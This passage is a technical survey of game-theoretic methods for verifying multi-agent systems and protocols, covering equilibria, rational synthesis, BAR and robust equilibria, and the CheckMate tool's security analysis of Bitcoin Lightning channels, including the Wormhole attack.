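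The core is another concept for groups that can make binding agreements. An outcome is in the core if no coalition can guarantee that all its members do better, whatever the remaining players do. Abate and colleagues note that the core is never empty when every player's goal either holds or fails. One outcome in the core arises when C, a largest coalition that can enforce the goals of all its members, does so. If a coalition D of dissatisfied players could also enforce all its goals, C and D together could enforce the goals of both, so C would not be largest. The core excludes mutual jamming on the channel but permits client 1 to transmit forever while client 2 waits.

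### Computing credible threats

Finding subgame-perfect equilibria requires repeating the punishment computation with restrictions on the punishers. Brice labels each position with the payoff that its owner demands there. A *negotiation function* then updates the label to the best payoff the owner can enforce when the others try to minimise it but must respect every player's current demands. If no player demands anything at the start, the first application gives the ordinary punishments behind Nash equilibria. The smallest labelling that the function leaves unchanged describes the subgame-perfect equilibria.

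In the signing game, let the payoff be 1 if both sign and 0 otherwise. In the first round, Barthélémy can guarantee himself 1 once Adélaïde has signed, but Adélaïde can guarantee only 0, because Barthélémy might refuse. In the second round, Barthélémy's demand of 1 rules out this refusal, so Adélaïde can also guarantee 1. After that, the labels no longer change, and the only outcome that meets both demands is that both sign.

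For parity and mean-payoff games in which players take turns, Brice proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a subgame-perfect equilibrium with payoffs in given ranges exists. The problem becomes undecidable for both Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria if each player must instead keep a running total, such as a battery charge, from falling below zero.

Mean-payoff games may have no subgame-perfect equilibrium. Suppose A and B pass a token back and forth, and whoever holds it may stop the game. Both get 1 if A stops and 2 if B stops, but if nobody ever stops, A gets 0 and B gets 3. If A never stops from some point on, B doesn't stop either, and A would do better to stop. So A must plan to stop again and again, and B then prefers to stop first. But if B is going to stop, A gains by passing the token on, so no plan is stable after every history.

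If a game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium, every specification trivially holds in all of them. A component would then count as correct whenever its strategy left the others in such a game, whatever happened next. Brice avoids this by accepting equilibria in which a player could gain at most ε by deviating, and using the smallest ε for which one exists. In the token game, this ε is 1, and one such near-equilibrium is for both players always to stop. Finding ε makes the problem somewhat harder, but polynomially many calls to a solver for NP problems are enough.

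### Designing one component

So far, no player's strategy has been fixed. In rational synthesis, the designer fixes the strategy of one component, the system, and the other players respond with an equilibrium among themselves. Dana Fisman, Orna Kupferman and Yoad Lustig introduced the cooperative version in 2010, which requires φ to hold in at least one of these equilibria. Kupferman, Giuseppe Perelli and Moshe Vardi later added the non-cooperative version, which requires φ to hold in all of them.

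Suppose we write the program for client 1 of the original channel, and someone else controls client 2. Fixed turns solve the cooperative problem but not the non-cooperative one, because client 2 can achieve its goal either by using only its own rounds or by transmitting all the time. The until-success program solves both. Client 2 can achieve its goal against this program, so every rational response does. But client 2 can succeed only in free rounds, each of which follows a success by client 1, so infinitely many successes for client 2 imply infinitely many for client 1. This two-state program therefore guarantees φ against every rational partner, although no program for client 1 can guarantee it against a hostile one.

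To verify a finished program, one can combine its machine with the game, which makes the program's moves part of the rules, and then check the equilibria of the remaining players. Brice shows that checking all rational responses is coNP-complete for parity or mean-payoff goals, whether the responses are Nash or subgame-perfect.

Real preferences are often more detailed than a single goal. In *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences*, Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2026) describe each player's preferences by an automaton that reads two runs in parallel and accepts if the player prefers the second. The automaton can express that a player wants to reach a target as early as possible, or prefers target B to target C only if it has visited A before. The preferences may be circular, as can happen when a player compares options by cost, performance and reliability.

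The equilibrium outcomes are again the runs that the other players can defend against each player's deviations. Bruyère and colleagues show that a compact automaton can recognise these runs, which reduces the upper bound for deciding whether an equilibrium exists from doubly exponential time to polynomial space, even if the outcome must also satisfy an LTL formula. The complexity is much lower than for LTL goals because the preferences here are already given as deterministic automata, which can be doubly exponentially larger than the corresponding formulas.

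When players have richer preferences than a single goal that holds or fails, the cooperative version of rational synthesis is PSPACE-complete, while the non-cooperative version is undecidable. With only such a goal for each player, the non-cooperative version is decidable. Checking a given program against some or all of the rational responses is still PSPACE-complete under the richer preferences. A designer can therefore propose a program and verify it, even though no tool can always determine whether a suitable program exists.

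### Changing the rules or the rewards

The pause rule made φ hold in every equilibrium by changing what the clients can do. A designer can often only reward or penalise behaviour. Najib and Perelli (2024), in *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design*, call the problem of choosing these rewards and penalties equilibrium design, in contrast to mechanism design, where the designer creates the whole game. Their incentives are reward machines, finite-state machines that give each player rewards that may depend on what has happened so far. The players and the designer all have mean-payoff goals, and the question is whether some reward machine improves the designer's payoff by more than a given threshold.

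A two-state machine is enough for the original channel. Suppose a success is worth 1 point to a client, and each client's goal is a high average score per round. The machine keeps track of whose turn it is. In every round, it gives 2 points to each client that transmits in its own turn or waits in the other's. A client can now guarantee an average of at least 2 by always following the turns.

Suppose client 1 succeeded only finitely often in some equilibrium. To average 2 points from the rewards alone, it must follow the turns in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. Client 2 must then be transmitting in nearly all of client 1's turns. Client 2 therefore averages at most 1 point per round from rewards and half a point from successes, which is less than the 2 points it could guarantee. This can't happen in an equilibrium, so both clients succeed infinitely often in every equilibrium. Taking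 fixed turns is one such equilibrium, and it gives each client an average of 2.5 points.

The reward machine has to observe both clients and keep giving rewards forever. The pause rule needs no rewards, but somebody must be able to enforce it on the channel.

### Equilibria with chance

Random choices can change what a player can enforce. On the channel with the pause rule, client 1 had no winning strategy because client 2 might always transmit at the same time. If client 1 tosses a coin whenever it is allowed to transmit, client 2 can't predict the result. In any three consecutive rounds, client 1 then succeeds at least once with probability at least 1/8, whatever client 2 does, so it succeeds infinitely often with probability 1.

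PRISM-games can compute equilibria between coalitions in stochastic games, but Brice recalls that no algorithm can decide whether an equilibrium with payoffs in given ranges exists if players maximise expected payoffs and may randomise. This is true even if the payoffs depend only on where the game ends. Abate and colleagues report preliminary results suggesting that rational verification is about as hard with chance as without it when players want to achieve LTL goals with probability 1.

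Expected payoff is also a questionable model of a player who plays only once. Brice's example is a choice between a certain €1 and a lottery that loses €100 with probability 0.99 and wins €10,000 with probability 0.01. Both have an expected value of €1, but few people would choose the lottery. The entropic risk measure accounts for this by giving a random payoff X the value

−(1/ρ) · ln E[e^(−ρX)],

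where a larger ρ means more aversion to risk. As ρ approaches 0, the value approaches the expected payoff. With ρ = 0.001 per euro, the lottery is already worth only about −€90.

At the extremes, a pessimist values the lottery at −€100 and an optimist at €10,000. Brice suggests that a pessimist can represent a system that must never fail, and an optimist an attacker who can try again as often as necessary. The existence problem becomes NP-complete if every player is one or the other, and can be solved in polynomial time if all are optimists. These players ignore how likely an outcome is as long as it is possible. This makes the problem easier but discards information a designer may need.

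All these methods require a known model. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers players who have to learn their strategies because they don't know the transition probabilities.

### Unknown goals, many equilibria and imperfect players

These guarantees depend on the players' goals, which the designer may not know. The until-success program protects client 1 only because client 2 wants to transmit successfully. If client 2's owner wants to block client 1's transmissions, client 2 will transmit in every round and the guarantee fails. A designer can repeat the check for several possible goals, or treat a component with unknown goals as hostile and assume that only the rest are rational. *Privacy-preserving Nash Equilibrium Synthesis with Partially Ordered Temporal Objectives* (2025) needs less information about each player, because it computes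 equilibria for players who rank only some of the possible outcomes against each other. This helps if the designer is unsure how a player compares two goals, but not if the player has a goal that the model omits.

A game may also have too many equilibria to support useful predictions. On the original channel, for example, rationality excludes no run. One response is to consider only equilibria that seem likely or desirable. *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2025) calls such equilibria relevant, for example those in which as many players as possible achieve their goals. On the channel, this condition selects exactly the runs that satisfy φ. Gutierrez and colleagues also look for outcomes that maximise the sum of the players' payoffs or the payoff of the worst-off player. But self-interested players have no reason to choose the equilibrium that is best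 for the group unless something coordinates them.

In a protocol, the published software can provide this coordination. If every client comes with the until-success program, the designer doesn't need to predict which of many equilibria the clients will find, only to check that no owner gains by modifying the program. This means checking whether given strategies form an equilibrium. Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023) study this problem separately from the verification of all rational responses in *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games*. This approach works only if the owners start with the published software. When different companies write the components independently, φ should hold in every equilibrium.

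Rationality is also a strong assumption. Finding an equilibrium for LTL goals can take doubly exponential time, and no real component can be expected to do that while it runs. With published software, the designer has already computed the equilibrium, so the components don't have to. Owners with limited abilities are then a smaller problem, since they can't find a profitable change where none exists.

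A Nash equilibrium doesn't prevent components from making changes that harm everyone, including themselves. If a software error makes client 2 transmit out of turn once, two until-success programs block each other forever. With fixed turns, the same error loses at most one successful transmission, but client 2 can shut out client 1 without any loss to itself.

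## Protocols with both malicious and self-interested participants

An equilibrium protects a protocol from self-interested participants, but a single faulty participant can ruin it, as the until-success programs showed. Fault-tolerant protocols withstand a limited number of arbitrary deviations but assume that all other participants follow the rules, even those who would gain by breaking them. A system whose nodes belong to different owners usually has to deal with both problems, and solving one can make the other worse.

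### Redundancy invites free riding

Suppose five nodes relay each other's messages. Relaying lowers a node's utility by 1 and a working service raises it by 4, so each node gains 3 if all five relay. The table compares three rules for when a node gets the service.

| Rule | One node stops: its payoff | Payoff of the other four | Does stopping pay? | Do the others survive one fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
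| All five must relay | 0 | −1 | no | no |
| Any four are enough | 4 | 3 | yes | yes |
| Any four are enough, and only nodes that relay get the service | 0 | 3 | no | yes |

Under the second rule, the spare relay is meant to cover a fault, but a selfish node can use it up by not relaying. In one Nash equilibrium, exactly four nodes relay while the fifth free-rides, so the next fault stops the service. The third rule solves both problems by excluding nodes that don't contribute.

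Amitanand Aiyer, Lorenzo Alvisi and colleagues introduced the BAR model for such systems in 2005. The name stands for three kinds of participants:

- Byzantine nodes may do anything, because they are broken, misconfigured or malicious.
- Altruistic nodes follow the protocol even if it costs them something.
- Rational nodes follow it only if no deviation would benefit them more.

A protocol must meet its specification even with a limited number of Byzantine nodes and any number of rational ones. One way to achieve this is to make following the protocol the best choice for every rational node. Aiyer and colleagues used this approach to build a cooperative backup service in which users store each other's data. It could back up 100 megabytes in under four minutes. In the model, rational nodes act separately, so nodes that collude count toward the limit on Byzantine nodes.

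### Robust equilibria

Ittai Abraham, Danny Dolev, Rica Gonen and Joseph Halpern added coalitions in 2006. A choice of strategies is k-resilient if no group of up to k players can benefit any of its members by deviating together. It is t-immune if no group of up to t players can make anyone outside the group worse off. A (k,t)-robust equilibrium is t-immune, and no coalition of up to k players can gain by deviating, even when up to t others behave arbitrarily. A Nash equilibrium is the special case k = 1 and t = 0.

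In the relay service, "everyone relays" is k-resilient for every k under the first rule, but it is not 1-immune. Under the second rule, it is 1-immune but not even a Nash equilibrium. Under the third rule, it is (4,1)-robust because a node that stops relaying gets nothing, even if another node has failed. It is not 2-immune, because two faults stop the service and leave the other nodes with a payoff of −1.

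Many games have a robust equilibrium only if a trusted mediator collects private information and tells each player what to do. The players would like to replace the mediator with a protocol in which they only exchange messages. Whether this is possible for every such game depends on the number of players n. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) lists the main thresholds for n. The last column gives the smallest n for one selfish and one malicious player.

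| Condition | What the players also need | k = t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| n > 3k + 3t | nothing | 7 |
| n > 2k + 3t | known payoffs and a punishment | 6 |
| n > 2k + 2t | a broadcast channel; the result is only approximate | 5 |
| n > k + 3t | cryptography and players with limited computing power; approximate | 5 |
| n > k + t | the same, and a trusted directory of public keys; approximate | 3 |

"Approximate" means that players may still gain by deviating, but the designer can make that gain as small as they like. A punishment is a way of playing that leaves everyone worse off than in the equilibrium, even if up to k + t players don't take part. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) proves matching impossibility results. For example, if n ≤ 2k + 3t, some mediators can't be replaced exactly even if the players know all the payoffs and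 can punish.

For k = 0, the first condition becomes n > 3t, the classical bound for reaching agreement when t nodes are Byzantine. In the second row, a punishment lowers the number of players needed for each selfish participant from three to two, but doesn't change the number needed for each malicious one, because threats don't deter a player whose payoffs are unknown.

### Attackers who want a profit

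Rational protocol design, which Juan Garay, Jonathan Katz, Ueli Maurer, Björn Tackmann and Vassilis Zikas proposed in 2013, makes the attacker rational instead of the participants. The designer moves first and publishes a protocol Π. The attacker studies it and chooses an attack A, which may include taking over some participants. The attacker's payoff u(Π, A) is the reward for each breach, such as learning a secret input, minus the cost of taking over participants. The designer wants to minimise this payoff, so the best protocol achieves

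min over Π of max over A of u(Π, A).

The designer doesn't have to make attacks impossible. It is enough that they don't pay.

A later application by four of these researchers concerns two parties who compute a result together. As in fair exchange, whoever learns the result first can stop and leave the other with nothing. Suppose this outcome is worth 1 to the attacker. If the protocol fixes who learns the result first, the attacker takes over that party and gets 1. If the order is random and hidden until the end, the attacker picks the right party only half the time, so the attack is worth 1/2 on average. If taking over a party costs 0.6, the attacker gains 0.4 under the fixed order but loses 0.1 on average under the random one. A profit-seeking attacker would therefore not attack the random-order protocol, even though neither protocol guarantees fairness.

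Often the designer doesn't know the participants' payoffs. Wojciech Jamroga, Matthijs Melissen and Henning Schnoor therefore ask which participants must want a security goal for it to be guaranteed. A set D of participants defends a goal if the goal holds in every equilibrium in which all members of D want it, whatever the others want. In games that have a Nash equilibrium, D defends a goal under that solution concept if, from every outcome that violates the goal, at least one member of D can achieve the goal by changing only its own strategy. If no member can, that outcome is an equilibrium when the others are content with it.

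Defending a goal is easier than enforcing it. For example, on the radio channel with the pause rule, client 1 defends its own success even though it has no winning strategy. But a goal can be undefended even when everyone shares it. In the relay service under the third rule, all five nodes want the service to work. If none of them relays, no node can start the service alone, so having no node relay is also a Nash equilibrium.

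### Is the worst-case attacker too pessimistic?

Cryptographers traditionally prove a protocol secure against an attacker who will do anything within certain limits on computing power and the number of corrupted participants. Critics object that this standard excludes useful protocols. It rules out fair two-party computation because of attacks that may be unprofitable, and it often requires an honest majority that nobody can guarantee. In 2018 Christian Badertscher and colleagues used rational protocol design to argue that Bitcoin miners' rewards and costs can replace the assumption that honest miners control most of the computing power.

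Defenders of worst-case analysis reply that the designer rarely knows the attacker's payoffs. An attacker may have bet on a fall in the currency's price or want to destroy a competitor. A proof that an attack loses 0.1 on average no longer applies when the reward rises from 1 to 1.3, whereas a worst-case proof doesn't depend on payoffs.

The traditional model is also optimistic in assuming that participants the attacker hasn't corrupted will follow the protocol without an incentive. Brugger, Kovács and colleagues point out in *CheckMate* (2023) that cryptographic proofs don't cover harmful actions that the cryptography permits. Such actions matter especially on a blockchain, a public record of transactions that its users maintain together. Rain explains in *Automated Security Analysis of Blockchain Protocols* (2025) that an attacker who finds a loophole in a blockchain protocol can usually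 keep the money, because the community treats the code as law.

Both sides are right, but about different claims. A guarantee that honest users lose nothing is most useful if it holds against everyone, including attackers willing to take a loss. The claim that nobody will deviate needs assumptions about payoffs, because it can't be true of every conceivable attacker. Brugger and colleagues' tool, also called CheckMate, checks the two claims separately.

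### Closing a payment channel

CheckMate's main test case is Bitcoin's Lightning Network, which lets two users pay each other many times while publishing only two transactions on the blockchain. The users lock money in a shared account, called a channel, and agree on a new division of it after each payment. Either user can close the channel alone by publishing the latest division, or both can sign a closing transaction, which is faster. If one user cheats by publishing an outdated division, the other user can prove it and take all the money in the channel.

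The tool represents a protocol as a finite tree in which players move one at a time and know all earlier moves. Each leaf gives every player's payoff as an expression with variables, so one analysis covers all account balances. Brugger and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified closing game in which Alice moves first:

| Alice's move | Bob's reply | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
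| close alone | – | α − ε | α |
| propose closing together | sign | α | α |
| propose closing together | ignore | −a | −b |
| cheat | ignore | d + α − ε | −d + α |
| cheat | prove it | −a | a − f + α |

Alice has a in the channel and Bob has b. Alice tries to steal d, and Bob pays a transaction fee f for his proof. The benefit of having closed the channel is α, and the inconvenience of waiting is ε. All six values are positive, but α and ε are infinitesimal, meaning smaller than any positive amount of money.

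The designer marks a path through the tree as the honest one, and CheckMate checks three properties of it:

- **Weak immunity:** a player who follows the protocol never gets a negative payoff, even if all the others are hostile. A variant called weaker immunity ignores infinitesimal losses.
- **Collusion resilience:** no group that leaves out at least one player can increase its total payoff by deviating.
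- **Practicality:** the honest path is the outcome of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so every player's choice is best for that player even after somebody has deviated.

The path is secure if, for each property, some strategies that produce the path satisfy it.

The path on which Alice proposes closing together and Bob signs is not weakly immune, because Bob can ignore her proposal and leave her with −a. It is collusion resilient if Bob answers cheating with a proof, since Alice then gets −a instead of α. We check practicality by working backwards. Bob prefers signing to ignoring, since α is greater than −b. He prefers proving Alice's cheating to ignoring it if a − f is at least −d, that is, if the fee f is at most a + d. Alice can then expect α − ε from closing alone, α from proposing and −a from cheating, so she proposes. If the fee were higher than a + d, Bob would let her cheat.

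Now suppose the honest path is for Alice to close alone. Weak immunity holds if α is at least ε and the fee is at most a, so that Bob can afford to prove cheating. Practicality fails because Alice gains ε by proposing instead, knowing that Bob will sign. Collusion resilience holds, but only if Bob would ignore such a proposal, which would cost him b.

Bob therefore needs two strategies here. He must sign Alice's proposal to be immune, but ignore it to keep her from gaining by it. CheckMate's definition permits a separate strategy for each attack, but a program that Bob installs in advance can do only one of the two. A (k,t)-robust equilibrium would have to meet both requirements with a single strategy. On the other hand, CheckMate allows all players but one to be hostile or collude, and it allows colluders to share their gains, whereas k-resilience does not account for such sharing.

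Immunity fails on the first path because the simplified tree gives Alice no move after Bob ignores her. In the real protocol, she can still close the channel alone. The full closing model has 221 positions and includes further moves, and CheckMate proved that closing together is secure in it.

### From the tree to a formula

The small tree has 12 combinations of strategies because Alice has three choices and Bob has two at each of his two positions. The full closing model has about 16 trillion. CheckMate avoids listing them by giving the problem to Z3, a solver that looks for values that satisfy a formula of logic and arithmetic.

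The formula has a yes-or-no variable for every move, which is true if the strategy chooses that move. One set of conditions requires exactly one choice at each position, and another requires the choices on the honest path. The property to be checked adds conditions about the leaves:

- Weak immunity: for every player p and every leaf t, if p's strategy chooses all of p's own moves on the way to t, then p's payoff at t is at least 0.
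- Collusion resilience: for every group S and every leaf t, if the players outside S choose all their own moves on the way to t, then the total payoff of S at t is at most its total on the honest path.
- Practicality: at every position, the leaf that the strategy reaches from there is at least as good for the player whose turn it is as the leaf that follows any other move.

For the path where Alice proposes, one of the immunity conditions is "propose → −a ≥ 0". The honest path makes "propose" true and a is positive, so the formula has no solution. This condition also gives the counterexample, in which Bob ignores the proposal. The left-hand side omits conditions about other players' moves because those players may do anything.

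When payoffs are sums of variables, all conditions are formulas of linear real arithmetic, which a solver can always decide. The tool represents an infinitesimal as a second number, which it compares only when the amounts of money are equal.

The best strategy may depend on the amounts, but a solution of the formula is a single strategy for all permitted amounts. Suppose Bob can choose between payoffs of b and −b, where b may be positive or negative. He can always avoid a loss, but neither choice avoids it for every b. When the formula has no solution, the solver returns a set of conflicting conditions. CheckMate uses these to identify the comparison it needs, here between b and 0, and then solves the cases b > 0, b = 0 and b < 0 separately. This process ends because the expressions in a tree can be ordered in only finitely many ways. In principle the number of cases can be huge, but the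 full closing model took only five or six calls to the solver for each honest path.

If some cases remain without a solution, CheckMate can exclude exactly those cases and report the resulting condition as the weakest precondition for security. An earlier manual analysis of closing together assumed that each user's balance covers the fee. When Brugger and colleagues removed this assumption, CheckMate derived an equivalent one. The earlier analysis also assumed that two amounts are never equal. CheckMate weakened this assumption by finding a condition under which they may be equal.

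### Routing and the Wormhole attack

Lightning users who don't share a channel can pay each other through intermediaries. Suppose Alice wants to send m to Bob through P₁, P₂ and P₃, each of whom charges a fee f. Bob chooses a secret and sends Alice its hash, from which nobody can work out the secret. Alice locks m + 3f for P₁, who can collect the money by presenting the secret before a deadline. In the same way, P₁ locks m + 2f for P₂, P₂ locks m + f for P₃, and P₃ locks m for Bob. Bob reveals the secret to collect his money from P₃. P₃ then uses the secret to collect from P₂, P₂ collects from P₁, and P₁ collects from Alice. Each intermediary earns f.

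In the Wormhole attack, P₃ passes the secret directly to P₁, who collects m + 3f from Alice while the locks on either side of P₂ expire. P₁ and P₃ together gain 3f instead of 2f, minus the small inconvenience ε of waiting, and P₂ has locked up money without earning a fee. For this group and this leaf, collusion resilience requires 2f ≥ 3f − ε, which is false. The attack is one of 16 counterexamples to collusion resilience that CheckMate found in a simplified routing game with 17 positions.

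Rain, Brugger and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling CheckMate for Game-Theoretic Security*, rewrote the tool in C++ and found the same attack in a much larger model of the phase in which participants unlock their money. The weakest precondition for security was "false", so no choice of fees or amounts prevents the attack, and the protocol itself has to change. Giulio Malavolta and colleagues, who described the attack in 2019, had already designed such a change, with locks that differ at every step of the route so that P₃'s secret alone is useless to P₁.

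The table gives the verdicts for the larger Lightning models. The times cover all properties and, for closing, both honest paths. The 2023 prototype took 10, 243 and 479 seconds for the same tasks on the same machine.

| Model | Players | Positions | Weak immunity | Collusion resilience | Practicality | Seconds (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing together | 2 | 221 | yes | yes | yes | 0.3 |
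| Closing alone | 2 | 221 | yes | yes | no | (same run) |
| Routing | 3 | 21,688 | only the weaker form | no | no | 7 |
| Unlocking | 5 | 36,113 | only the weaker form | no | yes | 11 |

In the routing models, honest players don't lose money, but other players can make them wait for it. The difference between losing money and suffering a smaller harm also matters outside Lightning. A model of an auction with three bidders satisfies only weaker immunity, because a bidder who doesn't get the item is slightly disappointed. The model also fails collusion resilience, because the auctioneer and one bidder can arrange for that bidder to win.

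### Solving the tree in parts

The 2024 version still turned the whole tree into a single formula, which limited the size of the trees it could handle. It didn't finish within an hour on a deliberately inefficient model of tic-tac-toe with 549,946 positions. The obvious remedy is to analyse subtrees separately and combine the results, which requires more than a yes or no answer for each subtree.

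*Divide and Conquer* (Bocevska, Petković Komel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a new company that may enter a market or stay out. If it enters, the established company can share the profits or start a price war that harms both. If the honest path is to stay out, the subtree after entry isn't weak immune, because a price war would harm the newcomer. The whole tree is still weak immune, because an honest newcomer never enters and the established company can always choose to share.

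The solution is to record which players are safe in each subtree. For weak immunity and a player p, the rules resemble those for computing a winning region in a safety game:

1. A leaf is safe for p if p's payoff there is at least 0.
2. A position where another player moves is safe if all its successors are.
3. A position where p moves is safe if some successor is, or, on the honest path, if the honest successor is.

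For collusion resilience, the tool records which groups can't gain. For practicality, it must keep all the payoffs that a subtree can produce under selfish play. Bocevska and colleagues proved that this information is sufficient and that the combined answers are exact.

CheckMate2.0 solved tic-tac-toe in about 5 seconds for each property except practicality, which took 37 seconds. The older version hadn't finished practicality after eight hours. To refute weak immunity for routing with three players, the new version checked 16 of the 21,688 positions. It found all counterexamples to practicality in that model in under 5 minutes, compared with 50 minutes for the older version. But it can be slower, because it makes many small calls to the solver instead of a few large ones. Proving practicality for closing together took 38,220 calls and 2.1 seconds, compared with one call and 0.3 seconds for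 the older version.

The largest model, routing with four players, has 144,342,306 positions and wouldn't fit into the 200 gigabytes of available disk space. Bocevska and colleagues generated its 1,440 subtrees for the unlocking phase one at a time, analysed each and kept only the result, which left a tree of 1,836 positions. As with three players, only weaker immunity held.

### Events that nobody controls

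Some moves depend on facts outside the protocol, such as a currency's price. Making the price a player would distort the analysis, because a price has no payoff and can't join a coalition. *Game Modeling of Blockchain Protocols* (Rain, Petković Komel and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes conditional actions, which are available only under a stated condition. At each position, exactly one of the possible conditions holds. Honest behaviour is then a subtree that prescribes a move for every condition, rather than a single path.

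The idea comes from their work on FAsset, a protocol that lets users trade substitutes for currencies such as Bitcoin on another blockchain. Each substitute is backed by collateral, which the protocol starts paying out if price changes leave it worth too little. To model this as a stochastic game, the designer would have to estimate how likely such price changes are. Conditional actions need no probabilities, but they can't express that a dangerous price change is very unlikely.

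*Extending Game-Theoretic Security of Blockchain Protocols with Compositional Reasoning and Conditional Actions* (Bocevska, 2025) adapted the security properties and algorithms to such trees and tested them on a first set of examples. The FAsset model has 6 players and 1,805,409 positions, and its security analysis was still under way when Rain and colleagues described it in September 2025.

### Attacks that are missing from the tree

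CheckMate's proofs are exact for the game tree it receives, but it can't find an attack that the tree leaves out. An early model of Lightning's routing, by Paolo Zappalà and colleagues, let each participant choose only whether to lock and later whether to unlock. Participants in that model can't pass secrets to each other, so it can't represent the Wormhole attack.

Rain and colleagues try to reduce such omissions by generating game trees with a program. The modeller specifies what the program must store about the state, which moves each state permits, who moves next, when the game ends and what each player receives. The program produces every combination. Two rules help catch forgotten moves. Players must always be able to do nothing, since people on a public network can disappear at any time. Every parameter of a move, such as the amount locked or the recipients of a secret, must take wrong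 values as well as correct ones.

The generated tree for closing a channel has 2,131 positions, almost ten times as many as the hand-drawn model. The hand-drawn model omitted moves such as Bob's option to answer Alice's proposal with one of his own. The missing moves did not change the verdict, but nobody could have known this from the smaller tree. The program that generates the closing model has 265 lines, and the one for FAsset has 4,300.

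A generated tree still contains only the kinds of moves that the modeller thought of, and it needs simplifying assumptions. In the routing model, each player may share the secret only once, though with any set of other players, because repeated sharing would make the tree much larger. The format also requires players to move in a fixed order with full knowledge of earlier moves, although several players can act at once on a real network. Each model has a fixed number of participants, so a verdict for four may not hold for five.

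An attack may also come from outside the protocol. *A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains* (2025) criticises tools such as CheckMate for examining protocols in isolation. Lightning's payments depend on miners, who decide which transactions enter the blockchain. In 2021 Itay Tsabary and colleagues showed that a payer can bribe miners to leave out the transaction that presents the secret, then take the money back once the deadline has passed. The routing trees don't include miners as players, so they can't represent this attack. The composable framework represents the application, the blockchain and possibly the network as separate games with defined interfaces, which lets a designer analyse how incentives in one layer affect behaviour in another.
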